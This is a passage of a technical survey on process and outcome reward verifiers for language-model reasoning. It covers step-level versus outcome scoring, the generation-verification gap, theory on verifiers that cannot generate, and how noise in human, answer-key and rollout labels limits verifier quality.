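# Process and outcome reward verifiers: can they exceed the model they check?

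## What verifiers do, and what it means to exceed the model they check

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a solution, or a single step of a solution, is correct. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator. Researchers mostly study verifiers and generators in mathematics and programming, where a language model solves a problem in many small steps and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. A generator that solves a hard problem only one time in five is still useful if a verifier can identify the correct attempt.

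Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as a script that compares the final number with an answer key. Others are language models, often no bigger than the generator and sometimes trained from a copy of it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that a learned verifier predicts its verdict rather than computing it as a program does. Learned verifiers can help with arithmetic even though the models themselves make arithmetic mistakes. The usual explanation is that checking an answer is easier than producing it, though Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, caution that checking may turn out to be just as hard, or harder.

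### One wrong subtraction, two ways to score it

A bakery fills 8 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 36 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does it fill? The right answer is 12. Suppose the generator writes:

1. 8 × 12 = 96 rolls baked.
2. 96 − 36 = 50 rolls left.
3. 50 ÷ 5 = 10 bags.

An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the whole solution and returns one score, say 0.2, for the chance that the answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) returns a score for every step, say 0.98, 0.05 and 0.40. Unlike the ORM's single score, these show where the solution went wrong. Comparing whole solutions requires combining a PRM's scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives about 0.02 here.

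Step 3 is awkward to label because its division is correct but it divides the wrong number. Lightman and colleagues avoid this problem by training only on steps up to and including the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise defines the label as the position of the first wrong step, because correctness can become ambiguous after that point. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) were stricter in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, marking every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.

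Whether a step is correct is a different question from how likely the solution is to end up right. That likelihood is called the value of the partial solution, and a model that estimates it is a value model. Suppose the generator restarts from the end of step 1 a hundred times and reaches 12 bags in 70 of them. The value at that point is then 0.7. After the bad subtraction in step 2, the value might drop to 0.05 rather than zero, because the generator occasionally goes back and corrects the error. If step 2 had instead been "36 × 5 = 180", a strict PRM should pass it because it is true, but the value would probably still fall because the calculation doesn't help solve the problem.

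The literature often conflates judging a step with predicting the outcome of a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes PRMs, which evaluate the current step, from value models, which predict where the solution will end up. But Xiang and colleagues describe PRMs as estimating the probability that a partial solution will lead to the answer. Human labelling can also mix the two. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as a major mistake if it made a false statement or if the generator would have to undo it before it could reach the right answer, and the second criterion is about value.

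Verifiers also differ in what they output. A discriminative verifier takes the problem $x$ and the steps so far $s_{1:t}$ and outputs a number directly, $r_t = \sigma(f(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $\sigma$ maps the network's raw output to a value between 0 and 1. A generative verifier first writes a critique, such as "96 − 36 is 60, not 50", and then gives its verdict. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the common way to turn that verdict into a score, which is to take the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no" at the end of the critique. Writing the critique takes extra computation, but it lets the model redo the subtraction before giving a verdict.

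### Acceptance, precision and choice

Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions to one problem, and a verifier accepts those that score above some threshold.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong solutions | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 18/20, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 16/80, or 20%. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the FPR, here 80%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 18/34, or 53%.

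So a verifier with respectable rates passes nearly as many wrong solutions as right ones, because wrong ones were four times as common to begin with. If a fraction $p$ of the generator's solutions is correct, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

With the same TPR and FPR, precision would be 95% if the generator were right 80% of the time and about 8% if it were right 2% of the time. Accuracy is an even poorer guide. A useless verifier that rejected every solution would give the right verdict on 80 out of 100, compared with 82 for the verifier in the table.

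Verifiers are often used without a threshold. In best-of-N, the system samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. TPR and FPR do not determine how well this works, because the result depends on which solution scores highest. If one of the 16 wrong solutions that got through scores highest of the hundred, best-of-100 returns it.

Best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed coverage, also written pass@N, which is the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is correct. A perfect verifier would reach this limit. The gap between single-answer accuracy and coverage can be large. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics, and it solved about 40% of a 500-problem test with one answer per problem. With 64 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct answer for nearly 85% of the problems. Majority voting, which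 returns the most common final answer, can also close some of the gap, and it takes much less computation than running a verifier.

### The first results, 2021 to 2023

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, labeled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, on those labels. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the top-ranked one was used as the answer. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was roughly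 equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size.

The comparison makes the small pair look somewhat better than it is. If compute grows in proportion to parameters, drawing a hundred samples from the 6-billion model takes more than three times as much compute as drawing one from the 175-billion model, even before counting the verifier. Verification also did not help when training data was scarce. Accuracy rose with the number of samples only up to about 400 and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly.

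Their verifier counts as an ORM because its labels came from final answers. But by default it predicted after every token whether the finished solution would be right, so until the last token it acted as a value model. This version ended up more accurate than one that gave a single score at the end.

Final-answer labels can mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right number by bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, show an example in which the model writes that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrives at the correct answer, 12. To test whether step labels fix this, they used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and trained an ORM on final answers and a PRM on human judgments of 9,856 individual steps. They then used each verifier's scores to weight a vote among 96 sampled solutions. The final answer was wrong on nearly the same share of problems,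 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with a right answer, 4.4% contained a reasoning error with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but the human raters disagreed enough that the order of these two figures could easily be reversed. Both are well below the 11.4% for the same generator with plain majority voting.

The ORM seems to have learned to approximate a PRM. Its predictions matched the human step labels, which it had never trained on, 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. This is partly because an outcome label on an early step depends on mistakes the generator has not made yet. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results on the final step alone, where there are no later steps to predict. They guess that it is simpler for a model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally and compare.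 They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to the right answer.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained on human preferences, and tested on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark well above grade-school level. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions. The team mostly showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because each one had to contain a step that the PRM had misjudged. They also tested the finished verifiers on Advanced Placement (AP) exams and American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) that were newer than the model's training data.

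| How the answer was chosen | 500 MATH problems, 1,860 samples each | 234 exam questions, 100 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The PRM's lead on MATH grew as the number of samples increased. The ORM did worse than majority voting on the AP exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, and it was ahead overall only because of the AMC questions.

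The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, so the MATH figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. For a fairer test, they trained much smaller verifiers on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. An ORM trained on the large PRM's verdicts about whole solutions also beat an ORM trained on final answers, so some of the ORM's disadvantage came from training on solutions that reached the right answer by luck. All these scores count only final answers, so the 78.2% is not the share of problems for which the system returned sound reasoning.

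Step labels still come mostly from human annotators or sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), but verifiers now have more uses. Zheng and colleagues report that, as of 2026, developers use them to re-rank finished answers, guide search through partial ones, and supply rewards for training generators with reinforcement learning.

### Four senses of "exceed"

A verifier might exceed the model it checks in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

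1. A model judges answers better than it produces them. Here one model plays both parts, and the test is whether its accuracy rises when its own judgments filter or reweight its answers; researchers call that rise the generation-verification gap. Setting the raw percentages side by side proves little. A model that solves 20% of problems and judges 82% of its solutions correctly has barely improved on rejecting everything.

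2. A verifier catches errors made by a model stronger than itself at the task. "Stronger" means that the generator, working alone, solves more of the problems than the verifier could. Cobbe and colleagues found verification still effective when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, which is an early hint that this can happen, and their suspicion about coarse heuristics suggests how. Any such claim needs the TPR beside it, because a verifier that rejects everything also catches every error.

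3. A trained verifier catches errors that its own base model misses. The base model is the one from which the verifier was trained, and the right comparison asks both to judge the same solutions. Cobbe and colleagues started their verifiers from the generators' own weights, which would have made a natural test. But they compared verification with fine-tuning, so their results leave open how many of the errors an untrained copy would have spotted.

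4. Generator and verifier together solve more than the generator, or a larger model, alone. The 6-billion pair that edged past a 175-billion model is the classic case. "Alone" needs some care, though. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the fine-tuned generator was wrong on 41.1% of problems when it answered once and on 22.3% when 96 samples took a majority vote; the PRM brought that down to 14.1%. About 70% of the improvement came from sampling and voting, with no verifier involved. A fair test gives the generator the same number of samples and lets it vote.

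A pair can pass the fourth test even when its verifier is a mediocre judge. In the table, a solution picked at random from the 34 accepted ones is correct 53% of the time, compared with 20% without the verifier, whether or not the verifier could have solved the problem itself. Conversely, if a strong generator writes a hundred wrong solutions and a weaker verifier rejects them all, the verifier has caught every error of a stronger model, but the problem is still unsolved.

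## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

Some problems take much longer to solve than to check. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but if someone proposes 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. For a well-chosen number of 600 digits, no known method can find the primes on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, while the multiplication is still almost instant. Another example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. With 20 points, there can be about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Checking a proposed route only means confirming that it lists each point once and that its 20 links exist.

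Complexity theorists call the class of problems with such quick checks NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The quick check can confirm only that a solution exists. If a generator claims that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle, there is no known quick way to confirm it in general.

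Checking is less clearly easier than producing for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion, which the generator has to find and the verifier only has to check. Checking is easy if every step is small, but written proofs leave out steps, and the verifier then has to supply the missing argument or realise that there isn't one. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which one of Kempe's recolouring steps fails, which was a research result in itself.

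Even where checking is provably easier than solving, a particular language model may not be better at it. Complexity theory describes how the best possible algorithm performs as problems grow. A trained model has fixed weights and learned both tasks from its training data. If that data had many solved puzzles and few checked ones, the model could easily be worse at checking.

### A perfect verifier that almost never solves the problem

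One might also worry that a network can't learn to check solutions without learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that it can, for a kind of verifier in which the two abilities look inseparable. An implicit reward model has no separate output for scores. Its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much more likely the model has become to write that response since training began:

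$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Training the model to score a correct solution higher also makes it more likely to write that solution, so a good verifier of this kind ought to be a good generator too.

Razin and colleagues call $r$ a verifier with margin $\delta > 0$ if, for every prompt, every correct response $y^+$ and every incorrect response $y^-$,

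$$r(x,y^+) \ge r(x,y^-) + \delta.$$

This is a demanding standard, because it covers every response that anyone could write. Their theorem says that an implicit reward model can meet it even if

$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta},$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of correct responses. So the chance of writing a correct response need not grow by more than a constant factor.

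The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the probability of every correct response under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rescaling shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, so each correct response scores exactly $\delta$ above each incorrect one. Rescaling also never raises a probability, which gives the bound. If $\delta/\beta$ is 10, the factor is about 22,000. A model that began with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of solving a problem would then have at most a one in 45 billion chance, yet it would rank every pair of solutions correctly.

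A model is an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially as the prompt gets longer, so that a manageable number of samples will usually include a correct one. A corollary is that if the original model is not an efficient generator, the verifier built from it need not be one either, since a probability that shrinks faster than any polynomial still does so when multiplied by a constant.

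Razin and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can produce something similar by training Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of routes through a network. Only one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the right route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a conventional reward model with a separate scoring output. But it produced no correct cycles when asked to write them itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

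The theorem shows that such a verifier exists, but not that training will find it or that a network of practical size could represent it. The construction uses the set of correct answers, so anyone carrying it out would already need to know them. The experiment offers some evidence that training can find such a verifier, but only for one artificial task, and ranking one right route above one wrong route (where guessing gets 50%) is far less than the definition requires. The same paper found that implicit reward models rely heavily on surface wording. They tended to do worse than conventional ones on paraphrased or translated responses.

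Other theoretical work examines how many examples are needed to learn a verifier. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves bounds for learning from solutions whose labels give the first faulty step, provided that the learner chooses from a sufficiently restricted set of candidate verifiers. Learning a verifier that never accepts a faulty solution also requires a source of guaranteed correct solutions and a finite set of possible reasoning steps. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows how verifiers learned one example at a time can improve a generator, and proves that this can require a different number of examples than imitating correct solutions. It assumes that at least one candidate verifier is always right. Such bounds don't establish whether the usual training of a neural network would succeed with that many examples.

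### Measuring the gap in trained models

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first systematic measurement of the generation-verification gap. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, they define it as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

$J(f)$ is the generator's average accuracy, $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score for a solution, and $w$ turns the score into a weight. The first term is the accuracy after giving more weight to solutions with better scores. In the simplest case, $w$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, and the gap is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. For the earlier table of 100 solutions, that is 53% minus 20%, or 33 percentage points. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the first sense of "exceed" requires a positive gap.

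They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the improvement still possible and then averages over problems. In the example, the relative gap is 33/80, or 41%. The adjustment matters for strong generators because one that is already 99% accurate can gain only one more percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle.

The team tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, most of which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and then judged them. In the multiple-choice method, the score was the probability the model gave to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In a second method, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The third method was a knockout tournament between pairs of solutions.

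Song and colleagues report that small models have a gap of zero or less under nearly all of these methods, and infer that a model needs some minimum reasoning ability to check its own work. Their full results on the GSM8K word problems are more mixed. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model fits the claim, with gaps from −3.7 to 0.4 points. But when only the 20% of solutions with the highest multiple-choice scores were kept, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.2, while Qwen-1.5 14B, a far more accurate model, lost 5.6. The pattern is clearer for written justifications, which gave small models almost no gain but always helped medium and large ones.

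These are the GSM8K results for two families when a model kept the solutions it had scored 8 or higher out of 10:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
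| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap rises with model size in both families, while the plain gap shows no such trend. Song and colleagues conjecture that, under methods like this one, the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of the computation spent on pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). In Qwen-1.5 it dips between the 4-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, so it does not quite grow "monotonically", as they say it does. The relative gap's upward trend also disappeared in the versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 trained to follow instructions.

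Models can benefit far less from checking their own Sudoku answers than the complexity argument implies. Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 puzzles, where checking a solution means confirming that every row, column and 2-by-2 block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its own answers raised that to 25.8%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%. Most of the other models gained nothing, and Llama-3 70B got worse. Song and colleagues guess that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics and very little checked Sudoku, though they admit they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

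When models trained on the answers they had accepted, the gap also fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but given many attempts, they solved fewer problems than before, possibly because they had been unable to recognise correct answers that they rarely produced.

Later evidence gives less reason to expect self-verification to improve with scale. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that self-verification brings little gain on any of its tasks. As models get stronger, they become less useful for checking themselves and more useful for checking models from other families, partly because a model tends to favour solutions that resemble its own reasoning. Song and colleagues' trend concerned the relative gap in models without further training, so this doesn't flatly contradict it, but it would be unwise to extrapolate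 that trend to today's models, which have had a great deal of further training.

### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

A model may have only its memory to check a factual answer against. When asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, it presumably relies on the same stored association it would use to name the capital, and the answer "Canberra" has no intermediate steps to inspect. Song and colleagues tested this with 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, and filtering their answers by multiple-choice score changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

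In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) nevertheless find a gap for facts that a model has only partly learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the paraphrases alone. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could produce the facts, accept true statements of them and reject false ones. All eight models learned to judge the statements before they could produce the answers. At some points judgment was well above chance while recall was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never did for one small model, Phi-4 Mini.

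The models' ability to judge the invented facts also lasted longer. When training moved on to about 1,000 unrelated sentences, it declined slowly and then levelled off, while their ability to produce the facts collapsed. When training replaced an old answer with a new one, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted both, because nothing in the new data indicated that the old one was false.

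Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The average results seem to show a large gap, but judging a statement is a yes-or-no question that a guess gets right half the time, while a guess at an exact price is almost always wrong. The last column of this table gives the score for a model that judges correctly whenever it can produce the fact and otherwise flips a coin:

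| Model | Produces the fact | Judges statements correctly | Recall plus coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |

On average, then, these models judge about as well as recall and guessing would predict. The difference between their accuracy and that prediction is easier to see on moderately familiar facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its average accuracy in judging scores was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% predicted by recall plus guessing. Partial knowledge could explain the difference, since a model that remembers roughly how a game ended can reject a score that is ten points off without being able to give the exact result.

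Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues saw no gap because the models had learned the trivia so thoroughly that the gap had closed. That doesn't fit well with the models getting most of the questions wrong. The source of the false answers may be a better explanation. Davidson and colleagues made theirs by altering true ones, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, using the same faulty memory that had produced them. More reasoning doesn't seem to correct that memory either. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left recall at 45% and raised judgment only from 73% to 75%, because the model accepted more of both the true and the false statements.

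## How the training labels limit a verifier

A trained verifier learns what counts as correct from labelled examples. Some labels come from people who read each step, some from an answer key, and some from a model that tries to finish the solution. All three kinds contain mistakes. Whether a verifier can become more reliable than its labels depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they follow a pattern the verifier can learn.

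### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a set of human step labels that much of the later work on PRMs uses for training or for comparison with new labels. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Their instructions defined a neutral step as correct and reasonable, and a positive step as one that also moved the solution forward. Lightman and colleagues got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive when they scored whole solutions, so their verifier mostly measures correctness rather than progress.

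The labellers could see the right final answer but no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards a particular approach. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The researchers kept adding check questions afterwards and removed labellers whose work quality fell too far. These checks don't give an error rate for the finished labels, but a 75% pass mark suggests the rate isn't negligible.

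Human labels are expensive, so it matters which solutions people label. In a simulation where the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, Lightman and colleagues found that choosing mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random. But this skews the data toward wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. The team also tried retraining the model that picked the solutions as new labels came in, which should have helped further, but training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose.

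### Labels from an answer key

Comparing final answers takes almost no effort, so ORM training sets can be very large. But a "wrong" label gives little information about a long solution, because the mistake could be anywhere. Lightman and colleagues point out that this gets worse on hard problems, where most solutions contain a mistake and the verifier has to infer which step was wrong. Answer keys also don't help with proofs and scientific derivations, as Xiang and colleagues note, because the argument matters more than any final number.

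A solution labeled "right" can also contain bad reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues found on grade-school problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team sampled solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, checked them by hand, and found that the share with faulty steps rose with the difficulty of the problems.

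ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step. About 1,000 of them answer problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and 259 of those reach the right answer through at least one wrong step. The solutions were selected, so this is not the rate at which a model would produce such cases. An answer key would still label all 259 correct, though a careful reader would reject them.

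### Labels from rollouts

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced a way to get step labels from an answer key without human annotators. It works as follows:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and a solution divided into steps.
2. Give a model, called the completer, the problem and the solution up to the end of step $i$.
3. Sample $N$ continuations, or rollouts, that each run to a final answer.
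4. Compare those answers with the known one.
5. Label step $i$ from the results, then do the same for the next step.

A soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. A hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{some } a_j = a^*],$$

where $a_j$ is the answer from rollout $j$ and $a^*$ is the known answer.

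Shao and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step. They tested the resulting PRM on 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter generator. The PRM picked a correct answer for 44.5% of the 500 MATH test problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting.

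Rollout labels measure how likely the completer is to reach a correct answer from a partial solution, not whether its last step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) traces much of the noise in these labels to this difference, since an imperfect completer often fails after a correct step. The completer can also reach the correct answer after an incorrect step.

Suppose step A is a correct first step in a hard competition problem, and the completer reaches the right answer from it 10% of the time. Step B contains an arithmetic slip, but the completer corrects it often enough to reach the right answer 20% of the time. If each rollout succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is $1-(1-r)^N$.

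| | Rollouts that succeed | Chance of a "good" label, 8 rollouts | Chance of a "good" label, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step A (correct) | 10% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Step B (flawed) | 20% | 0.83 | 0.97 |

With 8 rollouts, the correct step gets a "bad" label with probability 0.43, and the flawed step gets a "good" label with probability 0.83. Doubling the number of rollouts cuts the first probability to 0.19 but raises the second to 0.97. The flawed step is more likely to be labeled "good" at any number of rollouts $N$, because the probability that at least one succeeds, $1-(1-r)^N$, increases with the success rate $r$. Soft labels are also higher on average for the flawed step, at 0.2 compared with 0.1 for the correct one. Requiring half of the rollouts to succeed doesn't help either, because both steps would then almost always be labeled "bad".

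Shao and colleagues saw something similar when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer. With four rollouts, the two sets of labels agreed on 86% of steps, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives, where the completer reaches the right answer despite a flawed step. Their training labels used eight rollouts, twice the number that gave the best agreement, but came from a weaker completer that would presumably reach the right answer from fewer flawed steps.

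The completer's labels also matched the human ones noticeably less well when Shao and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 test steps from its training data. So the 86% may be too high for new problems.

A stronger completer fails less often after correct steps, but it may also recover more often from wrong ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this recovery as a source of inflated labels in models that reflect on their own work, and tries to correct for it. It then refines the labels over several rounds instead of relying on one fixed completer.

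Another approach is to trust some labels more than others. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the number of successful rollouts as a binomial variable and shows that, under its model of label noise, "good" labels are least reliable when only a few rollouts succeeded. It proposes measuring the reliability of a solution's labels by the average success rate of its "good" steps. Filtering solutions by this measure should remove many lucky recoveries, but it would also tend to discard steps like A, which are correct but hard to finish from.

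More recent checks give error rates similar to those Shao and colleagues found. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies rollout labels to a different task, writing software tests that expose bugs. Its human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, or about 10%. They were reviewing existing labels rather than labeling the steps from scratch, so they may have left some errors uncorrected.

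### The same verifier with different labels

The Qwen team compared these sources by training PRMs on rollout labels, on human labels and on labels from a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, that judged each step. They tested the PRMs on best-of-8, where only the final answer counted, and on ProcessBench, where a PRM had to find the first wrong step or recognise that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts, so a PRM that accepts everything scores 0.

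| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because PRM800K, the human-labelled set, contains different solutions from the other sets. Comparing the team's own rollouts with the judge isolates the effect of the labels better, because both were used to label the same 860,000 solutions.

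The rollout-trained PRM did better than the human-trained one on the easy GSM8K problems, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2. On the harder Omni-MATH problems it did much worse, finding the first error in 12.1% of flawed solutions (compared with 29.8% for the human-trained PRM) and accepting 54.4% of correct ones (compared with 86.3%). This roughly matches the example of steps A and B. On easy problems the completer usually succeeds after a correct step, so success is a reasonable sign that the step was correct. On hard problems the completer often fails whether or not the step is correct, so the PRM learns to reject correct steps.

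On best-of-8, by contrast, the PRMs were within two percentage points of each other, and none beat majority voting, which reached 66.2%. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's own rollouts scored slightly higher than the human-trained one. The team's explanation is that best-of-8 rewards a verifier for accepting a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer, while a stricter verifier may lose points by rejecting it. This may also partly explain why Shao and colleagues found their automatic labels better than PRM800K on MATH, since they judged their verifiers by final answers alone. They also suggest that their labels did better because their dataset was four times as large and because PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4 that differ from those of the open models they were checking.

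Each score from a rollout-trained PRM estimates the chance of finishing correctly, so multiplying the scores across steps counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. The Qwen team got better results from these PRMs by using only the last step's score, whereas the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. In four publicly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these PRMs had become more like ORMs in practice.

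If rollouts are the only source of labels, the Qwen team recommends labeling a step good if any of its eight rollouts succeeds. They tried every stricter threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance fell on both tests as the threshold rose. If a completer often fails after correct steps, a stricter rule presumably mislabels more good steps than it catches bad ones.

Their main remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Before filtering, hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally well on a set of 3 million solutions. After filtering cut the set to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better, perhaps because the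 noise had previously hidden the difference.

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a language model's judgment of a step can be unreliable too. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a model's judgments to label the steps of systems that search for documents before answering. Its research team agreed with 84% of the step labels in 50 examples. A separate audit with frontier models found strong agreement on answer steps (κ = 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but very little on reasoning steps (κ = 0.12). *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of judging whether a piece of reasoning adds anything useful, and notes that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. The same weakness would matter much more in mathematics, where reasoning steps make up most of the solution.

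### More labels, or better ones

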